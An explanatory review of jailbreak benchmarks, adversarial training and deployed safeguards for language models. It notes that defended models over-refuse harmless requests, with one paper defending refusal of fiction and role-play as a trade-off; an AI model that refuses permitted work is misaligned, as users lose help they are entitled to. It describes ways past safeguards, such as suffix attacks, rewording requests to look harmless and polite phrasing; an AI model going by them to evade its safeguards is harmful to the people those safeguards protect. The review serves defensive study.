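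*Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge matters when an attacker can try many times. The researchers sent a small open model 400 harmful requests in 100 altered versions each, collected 300 answers to every version, and scored the same 12 million answers with different judges. According to HarmBench's judge, only 2 of the 400 requests never produced a harmful answer. When a second judge also had to agree that an answer was harmful, the number rose to 23. The general shape of the results was the same under every judge they tried, so conclusions about how success grows with repeated attempts may be more reliable than the success rates.

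### Stored prompts, saturation and contamination

AutoAttack creates new adversarial examples for every model it tests. Training a network on old adversarial examples therefore gains a designer little, because the attack will search for that network's own weaknesses. Stored jailbreak prompts let researchers check old results, but a developer can block them one by one. Chao and colleagues even hoped that people would use their collection as training data for defences, but a model trained on it could do well on those prompts without being any harder to attack.

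To guard against a related problem, their rules forbid entrants to use the official judge while developing an attack or defence. HarmBench reserves 410 of its requests for the final test, and designers are supposed to tune only on the other 100. Both rules depend on developers' honesty because the requests are public.

Benchmarks also lose value when the leading systems all score about the same, which researchers call saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used AI benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that saturation was most consistently associated with a benchmark's age and the size of its test set. These were general AI benchmarks, but tests built on fixed prompt injections have also saturated, even though adaptive attacks still succeed. A saturated jailbreak benchmark can therefore give the false impression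 that the problem is solved.

### Contests with human attackers

One way to keep attacks up to date is to hold contests. Contests for image models had fixed deadlines and recorded only the best defences at the time, so Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench to stay open. The case for contests is stronger for jailbreaks, because people still find attacks that automated methods miss, as they did in the contest Nasr and colleagues ran for their 2025 study.

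A contest's results depend on its participants as well as the models, which is probably why PromptGuard seemed to make a model weaker in that contest. Nobody can repeat a contest with the same participants, and its prompts soon stop working on newer models. A contest is therefore most useful for showing that a defence can fail, and its percentages are a poor basis for a ranking.

Organisers can score entries more exactly when they plant a backdoor for competitors to find, because they already know the answer, as they do with image labels on RobustBench. *Find the Trojan*, a contest held at a security conference in 2024, asked competitors to detect universal backdoors in language models trained to refuse. However, finding a planted backdoor is a different task from writing a persuasive jailbreak.

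### Reading a leaderboard position

A high rank on RobustBench means no attack tried so far has pushed the model below its listed accuracy using perturbations within one distance limit. Croce and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee safety in use. The listed accuracy is also an average, so it doesn't show differences between classes. In their analysis of CIFAR-10 models, robustness to L∞ attacks was markedly worse for pictures of deer.

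On a jailbreak benchmark, successful attacks are more informative than failed ones. Anyone can rerun a stored prompt and read the answer, so a high success rate is evidence of a real weakness, once somebody has checked the judge that scores the answers. A low rate may only mean that the attacks were old or poorly suited to the defence. JailbreakBench's first table of defences used prompts built for the undefended models, and Chao and colleagues acknowledged that such tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. When a filter for unusual text protected Llama 2, the GCG attack succeeded 1% of the time, but the PRS attack still succeeded 73% of the time.

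A low attack success rate may also reflect a model that refuses too much. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests even without an added defence, compared with 9% for Vicuna. The organisers flag a new defence only if it refuses more than 90% of these requests, so one that refused 85% could still rank near the top without a warning.

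## Adversarial training and certified defences

Adversarial training produced the network in first place on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table. Both defences whose claims held up in Athalye and colleagues' 2018 tests also used it. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form by writing attack and defence as a single problem:

minimise over θ: E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

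Inside the brackets is the attacker's standard problem of finding the most damaging permitted change δ. The designer looks for weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training pictures x and their labels y. For CIFAR-10, the training loop ran as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Start from a random point within 8/255 of each picture and take seven steps of projected gradient descent against the network's current weights.
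3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, using their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, and return to step 1 with a new batch.

Step 4 treats the altered pictures as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

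### Why stored attacks were not enough

Repeating the search for adversarial examples throughout training takes more computation than building them once and adding them to the training set, but it can find perturbations that a fixed set misses. Suppose a picture has two harmful perturbations, with losses of 3 and 2. Training on the first alone may lower its loss to 0.2 and leave the second's at 2, so an attacker who searches again will find the second. Repeating the search during training will find it too, and the network can then learn from it.

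Generating fresh attacks in every batch helps little if the attacks are weak. When Mądry and colleagues generated them with the fast gradient sign method, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that a single step can produce. At large values of ε, it did poorly on ordinary pictures and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Training on seven-step attacks worked much better. The resulting network kept 45.8% accuracy against a twenty-step attack and 46.8% against an attack with a different loss function, so its resistance extended beyond the attack used in training.

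### The price of robustness on images

The same CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered pictures with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues argued that a robust classifier needs more complicated boundaries between classes and therefore a larger network. Some of their small networks learned only to give the same answer for every picture when trained adversarially.

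The protection also faded when attacks exceeded the limit used in training. On MNIST, where that limit was 0.3, accuracy dropped sharply soon after attacks passed it. Models also overfitted within the limit. In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found that accuracy under attack on new images peaks partway through training and then declines, while it keeps improving on the training images.

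More training data helps, and image generators can supply it, but the computation adds up. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost of a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the results:

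loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains however large they become.

The formula suggested that the previous record-holder was too large for its training data. With the same computation, a network less than a third of its size scored about one percentage point higher. The researchers then used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train the network that now leads RobustBench, with 73.7% accuracy under attack. They estimated that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time, and that accuracy would level off near 90%.

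To find out why, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the network. Assuming people would have recognised all the other pictures, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The attacks targeted the network, so this figure doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks aimed at them.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the pictures invalid, because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Leaving these out raises the network's score to 79.5%. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so even the usual limit of 8/255 doesn't always preserve the right answer. Other research had found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily, so the problem may grow as defences improve.

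Scale has also helped on ImageNet. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 network with about a billion weights, trained on about five billion examples. It reached 71% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations limited to 4/255, more than ten points above earlier work.

### Putting a text attack inside the loop

Developers can train a language model to refuse known jailbreaks, but this repeats the stored-attack approach. Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to a game of whack-a-mole, in which attackers keep finding jailbreaks the training did not cover.

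R2D2, the training method released with HarmBench, generates new attacks as it goes. The inner attacker may change the tokens of an adversarial suffix, which it searches for with GCG. A full search took 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 7 billion weights, so Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved them gradually:

1. Draw eight attacks from the pool and run five rounds of GCG on each against the current model.
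2. Train the model to make the harmful reply less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.
3. Train it on ordinary conversations as well, so that it stays useful.
4. Every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

GCG succeeded against the trained model, a version of Mistral 7B, 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B. The model's resistance improved less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. It scored 6.0 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat version.

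Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) described a stranger side effect in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. The R2D2 model refused a command to tell a story but complied when asked politely. Polite phrasing also got it to answer harmful requests. The training requests were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse that grammatical form. Like the image network trained on single-step attacks, it had learned a shortcut for recognising its training examples. Standard knowledge tests had missed the problem because they left out chat formatting.

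### A distance limit that no attacker has to obey

Xhonneux and colleagues gave the inner attacker control over token embeddings instead of tokens. For each token's embedding e, the attacker may substitute e + δ, with

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

The perturbation bound ε is 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model. Within that bound, the attacker takes ten gradient steps to make a harmful reply likely, and the designer trains the model to prefer a refusal under the resulting perturbation.

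This norm-bounded perturbation is even less realistic as a model of a jailbreak than the image version, because users of a chat service can't send embeddings. Training against it still helped models resist real text attacks. The trained models resisted GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR better in most cases, and the training took 299 times less computation than R2D2. On the model used to compare the two methods, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after embedding training and 40% after R2D2. Each test used only 40 requests, but a control supports the main result, since the same training without the attacks made the model no more robust.

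In this training, a single-step attack worked almost as well as a ten-step one. Single-step training had failed on images when the limit was large, but Mądry and colleagues had found one step adequate when it was small. The old trade-off remained. A larger ε made models more robust but lowered their scores on a knowledge test, and at the extreme the model was robust but useless. PAIR still often succeeded against two of the models.

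Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of a model's hidden layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) let the attacker change the activations at four layers, with a separate L2 limit for each. They reasoned that hidden layers represent more abstract features than the input does, so training there should remove unwanted behaviour more thoroughly.

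They tested the method on Llama 3 8B, together with embedding attacks and ordinary refusal training. These are the attack success rates, with scores on the knowledge test MMLU in the last row:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training alone | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| First words of the answer supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
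| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone stopped the plain requests but left the model slightly more vulnerable to PAIR. Adding the internal attacks made all four jailbreak methods less successful but also lowered the knowledge score. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that their judge overcounted successful attacks.

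But they also found jailbreaks by hand, and Li and colleagues later hired red-teamers who jailbroke a Llama 3 8B model with latent adversarial training on 75.4% of requests. Training against small changes to the model's internal activations evidently did not protect it from everything a person can try over a long conversation.

Newer methods choose the inner attack with actual jailbreaks in mind. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) have the attacker weaken the refusal direction, using only the components that differ most consistently between harmful and harmless requests. Because this training can make a model refuse too often, they also adjust its internal activations during use when a harmless request looks harmful.

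In *CHASE* (2026), the inner attacker is another language model, trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts without fixed templates. Training against it gave broader protection than training on templates, but the defended model also refused harmless requests involving fiction, role-play and games. *CHASE* defends this as a reasonable trade-off, since jailbreaks often use those framings. Such refusals may be acceptable in a customer-service assistant, but they would be a serious defect in a tool for novelists.

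### Circuit Breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains a model without running an attack in the training loop. The model learns to disrupt the internal activity that accompanies harmful output, whatever prompt caused it. Training pushes the new model's activity away from the original model's on harmful text and keeps the two close on harmless text and refusals. Leaving refusals out of the training text made the model more robust but less capable.

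The approach's main advantage over adversarial training is that defenders don't have to predict the attacker's wording. But it assumes that harmful answers share internal activity that training can find and disrupt. Yi and colleagues criticise the method for often producing repetitive or meaningless text, and Li and colleagues' red-teamers got gibberish in response to ordinary medical questions.

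The designers of circuit breakers claimed that the defence was highly robust even against unlimited embedding attacks. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported 100% success after a few simple changes to such an attack. Text attacks also succeeded against the defence every time in 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues.

### Which image limits came back

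The most serious limit of adversarial training to recur is its weak protection against attacks not used in training. Image researchers could at least train and test on the same set of permitted perturbations. Zaremba and colleagues point out that developers of language models cannot write down the set of possible jailbreaks in advance, so even a perfect search for the strongest attack during training would cover only the attacks someone had thought to include.

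The loss of ordinary accuracy also recurred in chat models, mainly as over-refusal. This is easier to miss than a classifier's drop in accuracy, which shows up on any standard test set, because researchers find unnecessary refusals only if they ask harmless questions of the right kind, in the right format.

The amount of computation adversarial training needs turned out to depend more on the attack than on the type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that R2D2 needed 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training, while training with embedding and latent attacks needed nine times as much. Bartoldson and colleagues give the same factor of nine for a ten-step attack on images.

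### Proofs about noisy copies

Certified defences try to use a proof to escape the cycle of attack and repair. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed rigorously in 2019, works with any image classifier. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often.

If the most common class has probability at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, no change smaller than R in L2 distance can alter the answer:

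R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.32. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the guarantee covers L∞ changes of up to 0.32 / √3,072, or about 1.5/255, far below the usual 8/255. More noise would extend the guarantee if the probabilities stayed the same, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. The program estimates the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

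SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and others proposed in 2023, applies randomised smoothing to jailbreaks. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, collects the model's answers, and returns one that matches the majority on whether the jailbreak worked. Unreadable suffixes often stop working after a few characters change. If random edits break a suffix 80% of the time, independently for each copy, a majority of 11 copies will refuse 98.8% of the time.

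SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on the assumption that a suffix fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. A role-play prompt can still work after many characters have changed. If edits stopped it in only 30% of copies, a majority of copies would refuse 7.8% of the time, less often than a single copy would. Yi and colleagues note that SmoothLLM's success depends heavily on its settings and on the type of attack.

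Erase-and-check was the certified defence that Schwinn and colleagues got around in 2023. To protect against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it works as follows:

1. Check the whole prompt with a safety filter.
2. Delete the last token and check what remains. Repeat until 20 tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of the 21 versions.

The guarantee holds if the attacker added no more than 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, because one of the versions checked is then the original request. It doesn't cover a harmful request reworded to look harmless.

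Stronger guarantees quickly require much more computation. If an attacker could scatter three extra tokens anywhere in a 40-token prompt, the defence would have to check 10,701 versions of the prompt. Repeated checks also cause false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would reject 19% of harmless prompts after 21 independent checks, though the real figure should be lower because the versions overlap.

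The image certificate covers every change within a set distance of the original image, including changes nobody has thought of. The proofs for SmoothLLM and erase-and-check cover only particular ways of adding text to a request, so they can be correct and still leave out most of the jailbreaks that people write.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger language models have not been reliably harder to jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues compared six families of models with 7 to 70 billion weights and found that robustness varied much more between families than between sizes. They concluded that training methods and data matter far more than size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found that size did not predict robustness among seven models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Zaremba and colleagues cite one study in which larger models were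 modestly but not consistently more robust, and another in which models trained with more computation were easier to jailbreak.

Time spent reasoning is a more promising source of robustness. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can let it do so for longer. At OpenAI, Zaremba and colleagues tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two models from 2024, without training them against the attacks. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker placed text meant to make it answer 42. A given attack's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when web pages contained instructions meant to hijack the model.

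Forty human red-teamers also found o1-preview harder to break when it reasoned for longer. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest, though the three settings in between hardly differed. Prompts that had succeeded at other settings worked 36% of the time at the lowest setting and 19% at the highest.

The benefit of more reasoning disappeared when an attacker model could rewrite harmful requests freely. The attacker often removed the obvious harmful purpose and asked for general information, which the target could give without clearly breaking its rules. The judge still counted many of these answers as successful attacks. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it can't resolve ambiguity in the rule itself. These rewrites roughly resemble Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid pictures, because in both cases the attack changed the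 input until the expected response was no longer clearly right.

Reasoning also did little against perturbed images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that attacks on a version of o1 that reads images succeeded 39% of the time even with the most reasoning, down from 46%. They suggest that a model must first be robust enough to follow instructions on altered input.

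To test this, they attacked three related image-reading models with perturbations of up to 16/255. The attacks tried to make each model repeat an insult written in a picture, with and without an instruction to ignore the writing. These are the attacker's losses after 300 steps, where a higher number means more resistance:

| Adversarial training | No instruction | Instruction to ignore the writing |
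|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model with extensive adversarial training. In a separate test, longer reasoning helped another model significantly only after researchers made its vision encoder more robust. Adversarial training on small image perturbations is therefore still useful for reasoning models, as preparation for a defence that works while the model is running.

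Longer reasoning can also give attackers more to exploit. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) confirmed the benefit of longer reasoning in open models, but found that it reduced robustness when attackers could see the intermediate steps. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini easier to attack by making it reason less, though a monitor could notice the unusually short reasoning.

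*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successful attacks came from programs that adapted to the model's answers. Robustness did not improve consistently from one version to the next.

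## Deployed safeguards judged by what an attack costs

No training method has produced a language model that resists every jailbreak, but companies release their models anyway. Several of them now judge their safeguards by how much time, skill and money a working attack takes, rather than by whether one exists. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, OpenAI accepts that any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks. Its stated aim is that attackers should need considerable time and effort to find them.

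A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in some field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain why Anthropic concentrates on these. A person without training who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. With a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Sharma and colleagues call their own similar calculation illustrative because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle by making the model answer nearly everything.

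### Layers of protection

A deployed system can combine several safeguards:

- Trained refusals: the model itself declines harmful requests.
- Input and output classifiers: separate models read the user's message or the answer and can block either.
- Activation probes: very small classifiers read the model's internal activity as it works.
- Account enforcement: the company reviews accounts that keep triggering alarms, and restricts or bans some of them.
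- Fast patching: the company reproduces each newly reported attack and changes the system to stop it.

OpenAI uses all of these for Astra. It uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model to decide whether to block the answer. For higher-risk uses, a probe can also pause an answer while another check runs. Accounts that look risky get a version of the model that refuses more, while vetted researchers can apply for looser settings. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the same trick is less likely to defeat both.

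### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues built their classifiers as follows:

1. Write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. Have a model without refusal training write requests and answers of both kinds.
3. Vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. Have a model invent further attacks.
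4. Train one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs.

After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can stop an answer partway through. Developers cover a new danger by rewriting the constitution and generating new examples.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated. They knew the system's architecture and had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours attacking the prototype (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six.

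The best attackers mostly reworded questions until they seemed harmless, or elicited very long answers that scored well with the automated judge. The scoring was apparently easier to beat than the classifiers. One report that looked like a complete success relied on a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response.

The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation than the unguarded model. It cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated attacks from 86% to below 5%. But the participants never attacked this version, so the evidence from their thousands of hours of effort and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

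### A cheaper successor

An output classifier that reads only the answer can miss harm that depends on the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation before it. This took 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce that, they added a lighter first classifier, which reads every exchange and passes on only suspicious ones. A false alarm from the first classifier leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so frequent false alarms are acceptable.

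In the final system, a linear probe does this first check. It multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model has already computed those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model, a probe of every layer would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. When the probe flags possible harm, the system averages its score with that of a larger classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either alone.

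Anthropic again paid people to attack each version, this time with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues count a high-risk vulnerability when one attack gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
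| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system exposed one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No participant got all eight answers. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the system refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, and some of those refusals may have been justified.

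The reduction in computation is clearer than the gain in robustness. At the first-row system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, that many attempts would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

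Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Even a successful attack can leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions while applying two disguises similar to those that had fooled the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower accuracy less.

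### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also put probes into its public Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check users' inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model for the same check.

Long inputs were the main difficulty. If a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores +5 per token and the other 99,900 tokens score −1, the average is −0.99 and the input looks harmless. The researchers instead averaged over windows of ten tokens and took the highest result, which in this example is +5. Their version also gives some tokens in each window more weight than others. These are some of the error rates, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a language-model classifier for comparison:

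| Error | Simple average probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The researchers set the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms on ordinary requests. Because attacks are rare, they weighted false alarms ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They got the best results by sending only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of error were wide.

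Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. This fits the 2025 tests in which Nasr and colleagues got past four input filters. A probe can still be worth using because it catches many simple attacks with almost no compute and leaves the checks that need more compute for the cases that require them.

### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

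Companies choose their own questions, rewards and participants, so figures from an outside tester are valuable. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to get harmful biological answers from the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours and a new attack, roughly 40 times the effort. Both attacks worked about equally well, and the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. It expects novices to take far longer than its experts.

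Progress has been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Companies had concentrated their protection on biology. More capable models were not reliably safer either. In one of the institute's comparisons, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Safeguards protect open-weight models least, because anyone running one can remove its refusals with little effort and switch off the outer layers of protection.

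The most recent of these times for a named model is six hours. According to The Decoder, the institute took that long to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried.

The number of expert hours needed to break a safeguard is a more useful measure than a plain "broken" or "unbroken", but it depends on the experts and their tools. Companies increasingly automate the search for attacks to find them before outsiders do. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Attackers can automate their work too. Kurakin and colleagues found that a stronger attacking model can succeed at prompt injection where weaker ones fail, so an unchanged defence may become easier to break as attacking models improve.

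### A thousand attempts

Suppose that a system has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, an attempt gets past all three 0.1% of the time. That seems safe, but an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts will succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the company bans each account after 20 suspicious attempts, an attacker has only about a 2% chance of succeeding with one account. Making 1,000 attempts then takes 50 accounts, and each may need a new phone number or payment card. The bans make the whole attack more expensive without making the model harder to fool on any single attempt.

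Real attempts aren't independent. A disguise that gets a request past one layer may get it past the others, and attackers learn from their failures, so their chances can improve. But repeating a hopeless prompt may never work. OpenAI therefore tests Astra against attackers who adapt over several turns, and reports the results by the number of attempts. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt.

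Patching limits how long a successful attack remains useful. If an attacker spends seven hours finding an attack that works on 100 requests, they have spent about four minutes per answer, but that rises to 42 minutes if the company blocks the attack after ten requests.

Gilmer and colleagues recommended in 2018 that researchers study security as this kind of repeated game, as people who fight spam and malware already did. Spammers change their messages, the filter's owners respond, and the spammers try again. Neither side expects to win for good, and the defenders do well if spamming stops being worth the trouble. Facebook's layered spam system, which Apruzzese and colleagues studied, is one example.

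Spam is an imperfect comparison because one unwanted advertisement does little harm. OpenAI argues that a single answer is also of limited use to someone trying to make a biological weapon, who would probably need repeated help with problems. Bans and patches can interrupt that help, but they offer less protection when one answer is enough, as it might be if the answer is a working exploit for a widely used program.

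UK AISI sees delay as the main benefit of safeguards. Other developers will eventually reproduce any dangerous ability more cheaply, perhaps without safeguards, so strong protection on the leading models gives governments and possible victims some time to prepare.

### Secrecy and outside measurement

Outsiders can't download a company's whole safeguard system and attack it, as researchers can with the image models on RobustBench. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their classifiers for security reasons, and OpenAI keeps its full safeguards report private. This secrecy seems to conflict with Kerckhoffs's rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Companies also patch these systems often, so a test result may describe a version no longer in use.

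OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after UK AISI reported the universal jailbreak, but according to The Decoder, a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked. A patch may also stop one attack but leave similar ones possible. Penligent, a security vendor, writes that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 came out, and that the institute expected further testing to find similar methods even after OpenAI had blocked the known ones.

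Defenders of the practice can reply that the public doesn't need every detail as long as independent testers get them. OpenAI has given UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some layers so that the institute could attack others separately. For Astra, four private firms could see which stage had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, although OpenAI had found some in its own searches and then tried to block them. Testers with this much help should find attacks faster than outsiders, so the hours they spend may understate the time an outsider would need. Leaving a known weakness open to keep tests repeatable would also put people at risk.

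This arrangement is a good answer to the criticism that the safeguards rely entirely on secrecy, but the public can't verify the results. The companies decide who gets access, and UK AISI's comparison of two systems names neither. A stronger arrangement would give outside testers the exact version that customers use, repeat the test after major patches, and publish the date, the hours spent and the kind of access the testers had.
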